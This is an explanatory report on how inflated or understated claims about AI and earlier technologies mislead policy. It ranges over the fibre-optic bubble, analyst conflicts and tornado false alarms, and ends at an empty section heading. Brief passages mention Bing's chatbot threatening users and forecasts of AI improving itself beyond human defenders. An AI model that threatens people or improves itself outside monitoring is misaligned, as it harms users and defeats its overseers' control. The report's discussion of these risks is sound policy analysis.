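A government can also focus its limited attention on the wrong danger. *AGI Hype*, a forum post, argues that AI companies benefit when lawmakers concentrate on AGI because, if it never arrives, the companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules on issues such as copyright and the concentration of power. When a commenter objected that a self-serving prediction can still be true, the post's author agreed, but wanted lawmakers to weigh research from the whole field before dividing their effort between near and distant risks. The post doesn't measure how much attention AGI has taken from other problems.

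Understating a model's danger mainly leaves less time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers' safety frameworks assume a weaker "precursor" skill will appear before the dangerous one, leaving time to build safeguards. Developers lose that time if testers miss the precursor or if both skills appear together. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an assessment that puts a model's ability at half its true level leaves defenders almost five months behind.

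### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Overclaimed danger may do further harm if people learn to ignore warnings. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because US forecasters issue so many false ones. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that 74% of the warnings over a then-recent five-year period were false alarms.

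*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a higher share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Reducing false alarms helped about as much as giving people more notice. The study concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

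Casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond. Within a month of a tornado warning, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to take shelter or any other precaution. But respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. The researchers urged significant caution about their result, and it is hard to explain how people could react to a rate they don't perceive.

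Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in the south-eastern United States. Local false-alarm rates didn't predict whether people took precautions, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. A cry-wolf effect is therefore plausible but not well established, even for a danger that researchers have studied for decades.

Forecasters can also lose trust by failing to warn. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examines both errors. Trainor and colleagues report that the study linked both to trust in the weather service, and linked that trust to how people said they would respond to a future warning. A developer that plays down a danger to avoid a false alarm could therefore lose credibility if the danger proves real.

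The effect could be stronger for AI, though nobody seems to have measured it. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, 35% of people defined a false alarm as a warning without good reason, and some talked of being lied to, even though the weather service doesn't profit from tornadoes. AI companies give people more grounds for suspicion. AI warnings are also harder to check, because a warning that a model could help build a weapon may remain unresolved for years, while a tornado warning proves true or false within hours. In the meantime, critics can count the AI warning as a false alarm, as some still do with OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

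### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Lawmakers can set the threshold for action explicitly, as in the calculation above, or implicitly, by deciding what counts as enough evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, most of them academics, asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

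Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others, and there is no record of a disaster that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 5% chance of failure per launch would complete nine in a row 63% of the time, so nine successes were weak evidence that the tenth launch would be safe.

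Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have demanded more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it should "take no action" on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues note that five of the people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose.

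The history shows that people can use a demand for evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that they are doing so here. Tobacco and fossil fuels are well-known cases because their dangers proved real. Learning how often early action is worthwhile would also require counting the feared dangers that never appeared, most of which are forgotten. Encryption is a counterexample, but Kapoor and Narayanan picked it for the same reason that Casper and colleagues picked tobacco. Undisclosed company ties are a good reason to read the 2024 article carefully, but they don't refute it.

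Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, such as by banning the release of certain models. Process rules limit how they do it, such as by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because the label produces information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and related measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one.

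Process rules could also weaken companies' incentive to avoid looking for dangers. Lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, since an opponent can use the document in court. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare developers' records, a company gains less by not looking.

Opponents worry that the requirements would burden companies and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. They are probably right that the burden on the largest companies would be small. A bigger problem is that companies may fill in the forms without revealing anything, as many vendors did with the GovAI Coalition's questionnaire. A rule is more likely to help if it requires something specific, such as a description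 of the tools and attempts used in each dangerous-capability test. In the example with 100 models, a government could use that description to tell whether the risk after a pass was 1.3% or 11.6%.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should restrict models before anyone has shown that they cause harm. The 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm that has already happened.

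### Policies that help under either error

Some precautions are worth taking even if claims about AI are badly wrong. Kapoor and colleagues argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences that doesn't depend on every developer building a safe model or keeping it away from criminals.

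To prevent hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to search for security flaws in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and paying security experts who report flaws. To prevent biological attacks, they recommend better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials. These measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI, so they are useful even if companies have exaggerated what their models can do, and they will already be in place if critics have underestimated the models.

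Restricting a single model is riskier. If the model is harmless, its users lose some of its benefits with no gain in safety. If it is dangerous, the protection may not last, since Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments can limit by controlling enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no similar bottleneck, they argue, so a government trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict more and more models and research.

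But resilience takes time to build, and restrictions can provide some of that time. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger still had no recorded fix in November, so a few months' delay could help a hospital that hasn't repaired its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. A president can restrict a company with a single order, but resilience requires passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies, which they concede the US government does badly.

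People can prefer resilience even if they think the danger is large. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that misuse of advanced AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but argues that strictly trying to stop such models from spreading would be ineffective and damage freedom.

Resilience is a weaker answer to AI that acts on its own and is much more capable than the people defending against it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and soon overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If this is right, repaired software and DNA checks would still help against human criminals but might do little against such a system. Governments would then have to act before it existed.

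Even so, the two groups agree on several policies. In November 2025 they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and his four coauthors want developers to be more open, independent auditors to check them, and governments to be able to track AI progress. They also oppose letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring.

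People who disagree about when a danger will appear can also agree in advance on what to do if it does. A government could announce, for example, that it will require stronger safeguards for any model that completes a certain simulated attack. This gives a commitment to those who expect a model to complete it soon, and sceptics who expect none to do so give up little by agreeing. The arrangement still depends on tests that draw out a model's full abilities, because a weak test might never trigger the safeguards.

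## What happened to inflated claims in earlier technology bubbles?

Around the end of the 1990s, companies spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of optical fibre, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was doubling about once a year.

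### The traffic that doubled every 100 days

The claim first appeared in print in a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi. It quoted Mike O'Dell, chief scientist at UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a September 2002 Wall Street Journal article, Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in the government reports that repeated it.

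The introduction to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published in April 1998, stated as fact that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, with the source in an endnote. Six pages later, the report called the figure UUNet's estimate. The Associated Press's coverage presented this company's estimate about its own market as an official finding. It wrote that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said", though no official had measured it.

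Six months later, Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, published a much lower estimate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. They started from published statistics for the public exchange points where carriers hand traffic to each other. They assumed that half of all traffic stayed within one carrier's network and that 40% of the rest crossed private connections, which left 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the total for the public points. Those points were handling about 1,200 terabytes a month, so the total was about 4,000. The 30% was partly guesswork, but an error in it would have little effect on the growth rate as long as the share stayed steady. Traffic through the exchange points was growing by about 100% a year.

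Coffman and Odlyzko also traced the claim to 1995 and 1996, when the web reached the general public and traffic grew about a hundredfold. That is a doubling every 110 days, so the claim was nearly right for those two years. By 1997, growth had fallen back to its earlier rate.

Simple arithmetic could have shown that the faster rate, a doubling every three months, couldn't have lasted. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started from the end of 1994, when the government still owned the main US network and its traffic was known. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of the world's 500 million users would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

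UUNet may have been talking about capacity rather than traffic. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that its executives had mostly meant the capacity of UUNet's own network, which was growing faster than the rest of the industry. At a 1998 conference, an engineer asked the UUNet executive John Sidgmore about traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity without either of them noticing. But the company didn't always make this distinction. In September 2000, its chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

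### Why the claim led to so much fibre

WorldCom gained from the claim because it made the company look like the leader of a fast-growing market, and its competitors gained from it too. James Crowe, the head of Level 3, which was building its own fibre network, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fibre supply therefore couldn't meet demand. Dreazen counts more than a dozen companies that built expensive networks believing that traffic was growing this fast.

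*What caused the telecom crash*, a set of slides by Odlyzko, compares supply with demand between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The length of fibre in US long-distance networks grew about fivefold, and new equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand grew only about fourfold. The table shows how his growth rates lead to that result, with total network capacity in 1997 set at 100.

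| Type of network | Size in 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private business lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the first row would have reached about 248,000 and total demand would have grown roughly 2,500-fold. A 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. The builders' plans made sense if the growth rate was right, so an error in that one number could do a lot of damage.

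Some of them also believed that new capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko tested this on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States. Its operators tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, but traffic rose above its usual growth trend only briefly. Over almost five years, traffic grew by a steady 88% a year.

### Why the people with the data kept quiet

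The carriers treated their traffic figures as trade secrets. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* describes how market analysts had to piece together an overall picture from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate data. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995.

Engineers at the large carriers nevertheless knew that the claim was false. Odlyzko reports their accounts in *off-topic*, a summary he posted to the mailing list in 2010. They could see how much traffic UUNet exchanged with their own networks, and they heard from suppliers how much equipment it was buying. By the late 1990s they were "rolling [their] eyes" at UUNet's figures, but they didn't say so in public.

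Managers at Genuity, another carrier, decided that speaking out would hurt the company because people might think it was losing customers. The fear was reasonable, because if people believed the market had grown twelvefold in a year, a carrier that admitted its traffic had only doubled would seem to have lost more than 80% of its market share. In the theory of unravelling, companies with good results publish them, and buyers become suspicious of companies that don't. But these buyers expected far too much growth, so an honest carrier had more to lose by publishing its results than by staying silent.

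AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year, but the company's own researchers had published a figure of twofold. Managers learned of the discrepancy in late 2000, when customers asked about it. At a meeting, Odlyzko persuaded them that the lower figure was right. This meant AT&T's market share was doubling each year, because its own traffic was growing fourfold. Despite this good news, many of those at the meeting seemed disappointed. The story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

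Other engineers told Odlyzko that they hadn't wanted to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, or that the claim was useful in arguments over budgets. Newcomers at small companies often believed it because their own traffic was growing so fast, and one remembered a thousandfold increase in two years. The claim could spread without a conspiracy and without most of the people involved lying.

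These are memories from a decade later, and people may prefer to remember that they weren't fooled. But the AT&T research from 1998 shows that the correct figure was available at the time.

### What was left after the crash

The claim survived published corrections until the market collapsed. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year in the two years before Dreazen's article, and most long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy protection. Only 2.7% of the installed fibre in the United States was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste somewhat, because digging a trench costs much more than adding spare strands to it.

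Not everyone blamed the false growth rate. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported that some analysts doubted there was a glut. Most routes between major cities were filling up quickly, and the analysts blamed companies that had put growth ahead of everything else. Kevin Werbach, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, compared WorldCom's critics to people who blame the man with the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters. Vint Cerf, a WorldCom executive who had helped to design the internet, conceded that traffic had never grown by close to 1,000% a year but called the claim an honest account of customers' orders. The false rate made each new network look like a good investment, although Werbach is right that nobody forced a dozen companies to build similar ones.

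Reed Hundt, who led the FCC until 1997, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he told Dreazen there was "just no way" traffic could have justified all those networks.

The internet itself did well. Odlyzko points out in his slides that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising during the crash, while the companies that supplied the networks collapsed. Traffic has kept growing since, though more slowly. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) measured growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024 at internet exchange points. At the 2024 rate, traffic doubles about every four and a half years.

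### Share tips from the bankers' colleagues

Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst at the bank Salomon Smith Barney, recommended Level 3 to investors in April 1998. He wrote that bandwidth, like an attic, would fill up however much of it there was. Investors used such research to decide which shares to buy. But banks also earned fees from the companies their analysts rated, for example by selling those companies' shares to the public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission called Grubman the "linchpin" of his bank's efforts to win such business from telecoms companies.

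Grubman's private opinions sometimes differed sharply from his published ones. Light Reading's *Grubman Was Right!* reports that he called Focal Communications shares a "pig" in an e-mail while he and his colleagues were urging investors to buy them. Focal had lost about $138 million between 1996 and 2000 and had never made a profit.

Henry Blodget, who covered internet companies for Merrill Lynch, did much the same. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* says that research on GoTo.com, a search company, left out negative views he had expressed in private. GoTo also influenced what Merrill published, according to an affidavit described in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture’s ‘Victim’ Role in Merrill Controversy Open to Interpretation*. After the company complained, Merrill moved its forecast of GoTo's first profit from early 2003 to 2002.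 In June 2001, GoTo gave a banking deal to one of Merrill's rivals, and Blodget quickly downgraded GoTo's shares, which fell about 11% that day.

Investors had no access to Grubman's e-mails, although they could look up Focal's losses. Debases Kanjilal, a paediatrician and Merrill client, claimed he lost half a million dollars after Blodget kept a "buy" rating on the falling shares of the internet company InfoSpace. According to CNNfn's *Merrill settles complaint* (2001), Merrill paid him $400,000 to settle the case. The e-mails came out when New York's attorney general investigated ten large banks, which agreed to a settlement in 2003. Regulators also barred Grubman from the industry for life.

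Grubman's lawyer argued that Grubman honestly held his views and that the "overwhelming majority" of analysts had agreed with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salomon to Pay $5 Million to Settle Grubman Allegations*. The "pig" e-mail makes his honesty hard to believe, at least about Focal. Most analysts may well have agreed with him, but that is a weak defence if they also worked for banks that wanted telecoms business.

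Merrill's research on GoTo was fraudulent, but the company's technology was as good as advertised, and it would have been a serious mistake to dismiss it as worthless. GoTo let advertisers bid for places in its search results and pay for each click. Yahoo bought the company in 2003, and this way of selling advertisements became Google's main source of income.

### The railway mania

People who defend today's spending on AI often cite Britain's railways. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) summarises the usual story that investors lost their money in the 1840s but the country got its railways. The three historians of bubbles he consulted took a less favourable view.

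Promoters of new railway lines claimed that the lines would attract enough passengers and freight to pay good returns. The promoters and the engineers and lawyers they hired all gained if the public bought shares. Odlyzko estimates that construction cost as much, relative to the size of the economy, as $4 trillion to $5 trillion would in the modern United States. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

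Railway investors could have checked the claim much more easily than investors in fibre. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), trustworthy figures already showed that demand would be too low to produce the expected profits. The Times and The Economist both opposed the mania, to little effect. It ended because the finished lines earned disappointing income and construction cost more than forecast. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

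Economists still disagree about whether the share prices were irrational, because changes in dividends, growth and risk may explain much of the rise and fall. The railways themselves worked. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the boom left Britain with an inefficient network, but thinks central planners would probably have built a worse one, because most experts of the time misunderstood what railways were for.

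The earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, ended differently. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative yet profitable for its investors. Dismissing the 1830s lines because of the speculation would have meant missing a good investment, though an investor who relied on their success ten years later could have been ruined.

### Two reviews that went further than their evidence

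Official reviewers did check the claims made for machine translation. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated selected Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within three to five years. Such predictions brought researchers funding, and US military and intelligence agencies paid for much of the work because they wanted to read Soviet science.

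In 1964 the government appointed a committee of scientists, known as ALPAC, to examine the results. The agencies could check them by comparing the machines' translations with their own translators' work. In its 1966 report, ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of a useful system. US funding for machine translation then collapsed and stayed low for about a decade.

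ALPAC was right about the machines it examined, and Dostert's forecast had failed. But the US Air Force began using the Systran translation system in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts between English and French. Both were useful because Systran's readers needed only rough translations and weather forecasts use a narrow vocabulary. People now use machine translation every day for most kinds of text.

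The cuts to machine translation funding after the 1966 ALPAC report may not have delayed progress. Modern systems learn from huge collections of translated text, which didn't exist in 1966, and need far more computing power than anyone had then. ALPAC had also recommended support for basic research on language and computers, so the funders went further than the report recommended.

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, a mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics. Lighthill found that the field had produced much less than its researchers had promised, and gave the "combinatorial explosion" as one of the main reasons. A chess player, for example, typically has about 30 possible moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means about 656 billion. Programs that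 worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones. Britain sharply cut its support for AI research, then launched a large new computing programme in 1983.

The combinatorial explosion was real, and a faster computer alone can't overcome it for long. But researchers found ways for chess programs to ignore most bad moves, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Lighthill correctly described what stopped the programs of 1973, but he was too ready to treat it as a lasting limit on the field. Bowman found the same mistake in papers about language models almost fifty years later.

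### Would a crash show that AI was hype?

There are serious arguments on both sides about whether investment in AI is a bubble. In October 2025, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' shares looked overpriced and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. Serazio also questions whether the industry will ever be profitable. But Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that month that this boom differed from the dot-com one because the most highly valued companies had real earnings. That is a good argument about established technology companies, but a weaker one about developers that spend more than they earn.

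Investors could lose heavily even if every claim about what the models can do is true. When bandwidth prices fell by 65% a year for two years, each unit sold for about 12% of its old price. If a carrier's traffic doubled in each of those years, it carried four times as much data for about half the income. An AI developer could go bankrupt in the same way if several rivals offered equally good models and prices collapsed.

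Governments could easily mistake such a crash for proof that AI had been hype, and they might then relax their precautions just as capable models became cheaper for everyone, including criminals. A failing developer might also cut its spending on safety tests or on protecting its model weights. Rising share prices are equally poor evidence that a model is capable, since investors in the 1840s and 1990s bid up shares on forecasts that were wrong.

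The comparison with fibre also has limits. Carriers could use cables from the 1990s for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so an AI crash might leave less usable equipment behind. Only the carriers could measure their traffic directly, whereas anyone can try a public AI model, and many organisations test such models. A false claim about a released model's abilities should therefore be easier to expose than the 100-day figure was.

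Claims about how much AI is speeding up AI research are much more like the traffic figure. The companies hold nearly all the data, and a high number can attract investors. If people believe that the leading companies' research has sped up tenfold, a company that honestly reports a twofold gain will appear to be falling behind, just as Genuity feared. This incentive to exaggerate works against the incentive to understate a dangerous capability, so outsiders can't assume that a published figure is too low.

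The traffic case also shows the risk of assuming that a short burst of growth will continue, as people did with the figures from 1995 and 1996. The same risk applies to the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of how fast models' hacking abilities are growing, although progress so far has been faster than the institute estimated.

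## Which checks have corrected inflated claims before, and by how much?

In 1998, researchers at AT&T published a correct figure for internet growth, but people kept repeating a false one until the market crashed. Some other checks on inflated claims have worked better, and researchers have measured the effects of several.

### Naming the goal before the trial

A medical trial usually measures many things, such as heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and deaths. If researchers can choose their main result after seeing the data, a useless drug can easily look useful. At the usual standard of statistical significance, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%.

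A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name their main measure in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared heart trials from before and after registration became standard, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure. All 25 later trials had been registered, and 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

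In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), about the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other explanations. Placebos were used in 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones, so the later trials weren't comparing drugs with stronger treatments. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, so their influence hadn't disappeared. But ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment has less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

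The results for deaths are another reason to doubt that registration alone caused the fall in positive results. Researchers can't easily redefine death, so registration should have had little effect on these results. Yet 5 of the 24 early trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most 1 of the 25 later ones. Chance could explain a difference this small, but the later treatments may also have been less effective. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, but the 12 trials with benefits on other measures are good evidence that it contributed.

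Registration doesn't remove the sponsor's influence. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* reviewed 83 registered heart trials with public results and found that 55% of the company-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 25% of the others. Companies may choose more promising drugs or easier comparisons. Researchers can also register a trial and never post its results. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, they posted results for 36% of trials from 2007, when the registry added a results database, and for less than a quarter of those from earlier years.

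### Proof that a drug works

From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug did what its maker claimed.

The new rule also covered drugs that had come onto the market since 1938. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and panels of outside experts examined the evidence for each advertised use. Of the 3,443 products in the review, the FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective by 1984, with 167 still undecided. Almost a third of the products the FDA had ruled on therefore lacked adequate evidence that they worked, although doctors had prescribed many of them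 for decades.

These figures measure how inflated the claims were before the law, not how much the law improved later ones. The review was also very slow, and companies could keep selling many of the drugs while they waited for a decision. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done little to reduce spending on useless ones. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962. If Peltzman was even partly right, some patients went without drugs that would have helped them.

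### Who pays the checker?

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made highly polluting factories hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, because a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees and plants paid an average of only 24,000.

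In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
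| Fee | 24,000 rupees on average, open to bargaining | 45,000 rupees, fixed in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | None | 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter, 52,500 for the most accurate half |

In the ordinary audits, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it. When engineering colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

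The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the reform changed how firms behaved rather than only replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But it didn't end the cheating. In the reformed audits, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

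Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. The average reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of a few plants with extreme readings.

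Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests this pay had its own effect. The researchers argue that the changes also depend on each other. For example, a higher fee doesn't help if nobody checks the work, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

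Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank selling a bundle of mortgages to investors chose and paid the agency that rated the bundle, and could take its business elsewhere. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

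Honest credit rating agencies would have made some of the same mistakes, because few people expected house prices to fall so far. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the conflict of interest also mattered. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. After the crisis, Congress restricted the extra services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated, but still let those companies pay for their ratings.

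### Separating research from sales

Analysts at investment banks had recommended shares that they criticised in private. In 2003 and 2004, twelve banks agreed to keep their analysts separate from the bankers who sold services to the companies the analysts covered. The banks also paid more than $1.4 billion, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014).

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative after the settlement and related new rules. Many brokers also switched from five grades to three at about the same time, so ratings from before and after are harder to compare.

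Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, had a better comparison because the settlement covered only some banks. Analysts' bias towards their bank's clients fell substantially at the banks that settled but remained strong at the rest. New industry rules applied to both groups, so the settlement's penalties and stricter terms probably made the difference. But the banks that settled included the largest and most closely watched, so they might have improved more even without the settlement.

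Other studies found less benefit. *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior* (Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, 2010) describes research in which the settlement had no effect on relative bias in analysts' forecasts. Ratings and forecasts are different products, so both findings could be right. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) confirmed that conflicted analysts had been too optimistic, especially during the late-1990s bubble, but share prices and trading volumes suggested that the market had discounted their opinions even then. Some individual investors may still have believed the ratings, as the Merrill client in the InfoSpace case said he had.

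In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) explains that existing rules had largely replaced them. A court record at NYU Law shows that the judge granted the request. Regulators have revised the general rules since the period that Corwin and colleagues studied, when those rules alone were not enough.

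### Predicting shapes that nobody has published

Biologists have long tried to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. When they test a method on proteins whose shapes they already know, they can adjust it, knowingly or not, until it gives the right answers. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, prevents this. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape but not yet published it give the sequence to the organisers. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors score them without knowing which team made which.

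Scores for predicted protein shapes run from 0 to 100, and a prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. In 2016, the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins was still about 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 59 in 2018, and in 2020 its successor scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. DeepMind later released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

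Nobody seems to have measured how much CASP reduced exaggeration in ordinary research papers. Its best-documented success was quickly confirming DeepMind's extraordinary claim in 2020 about predicting protein structures. Sceptics couldn't reasonably say that DeepMind had chosen easy proteins or trained on the answers, because DeepMind had no control over the test.

### A hospital checks Epic's figures

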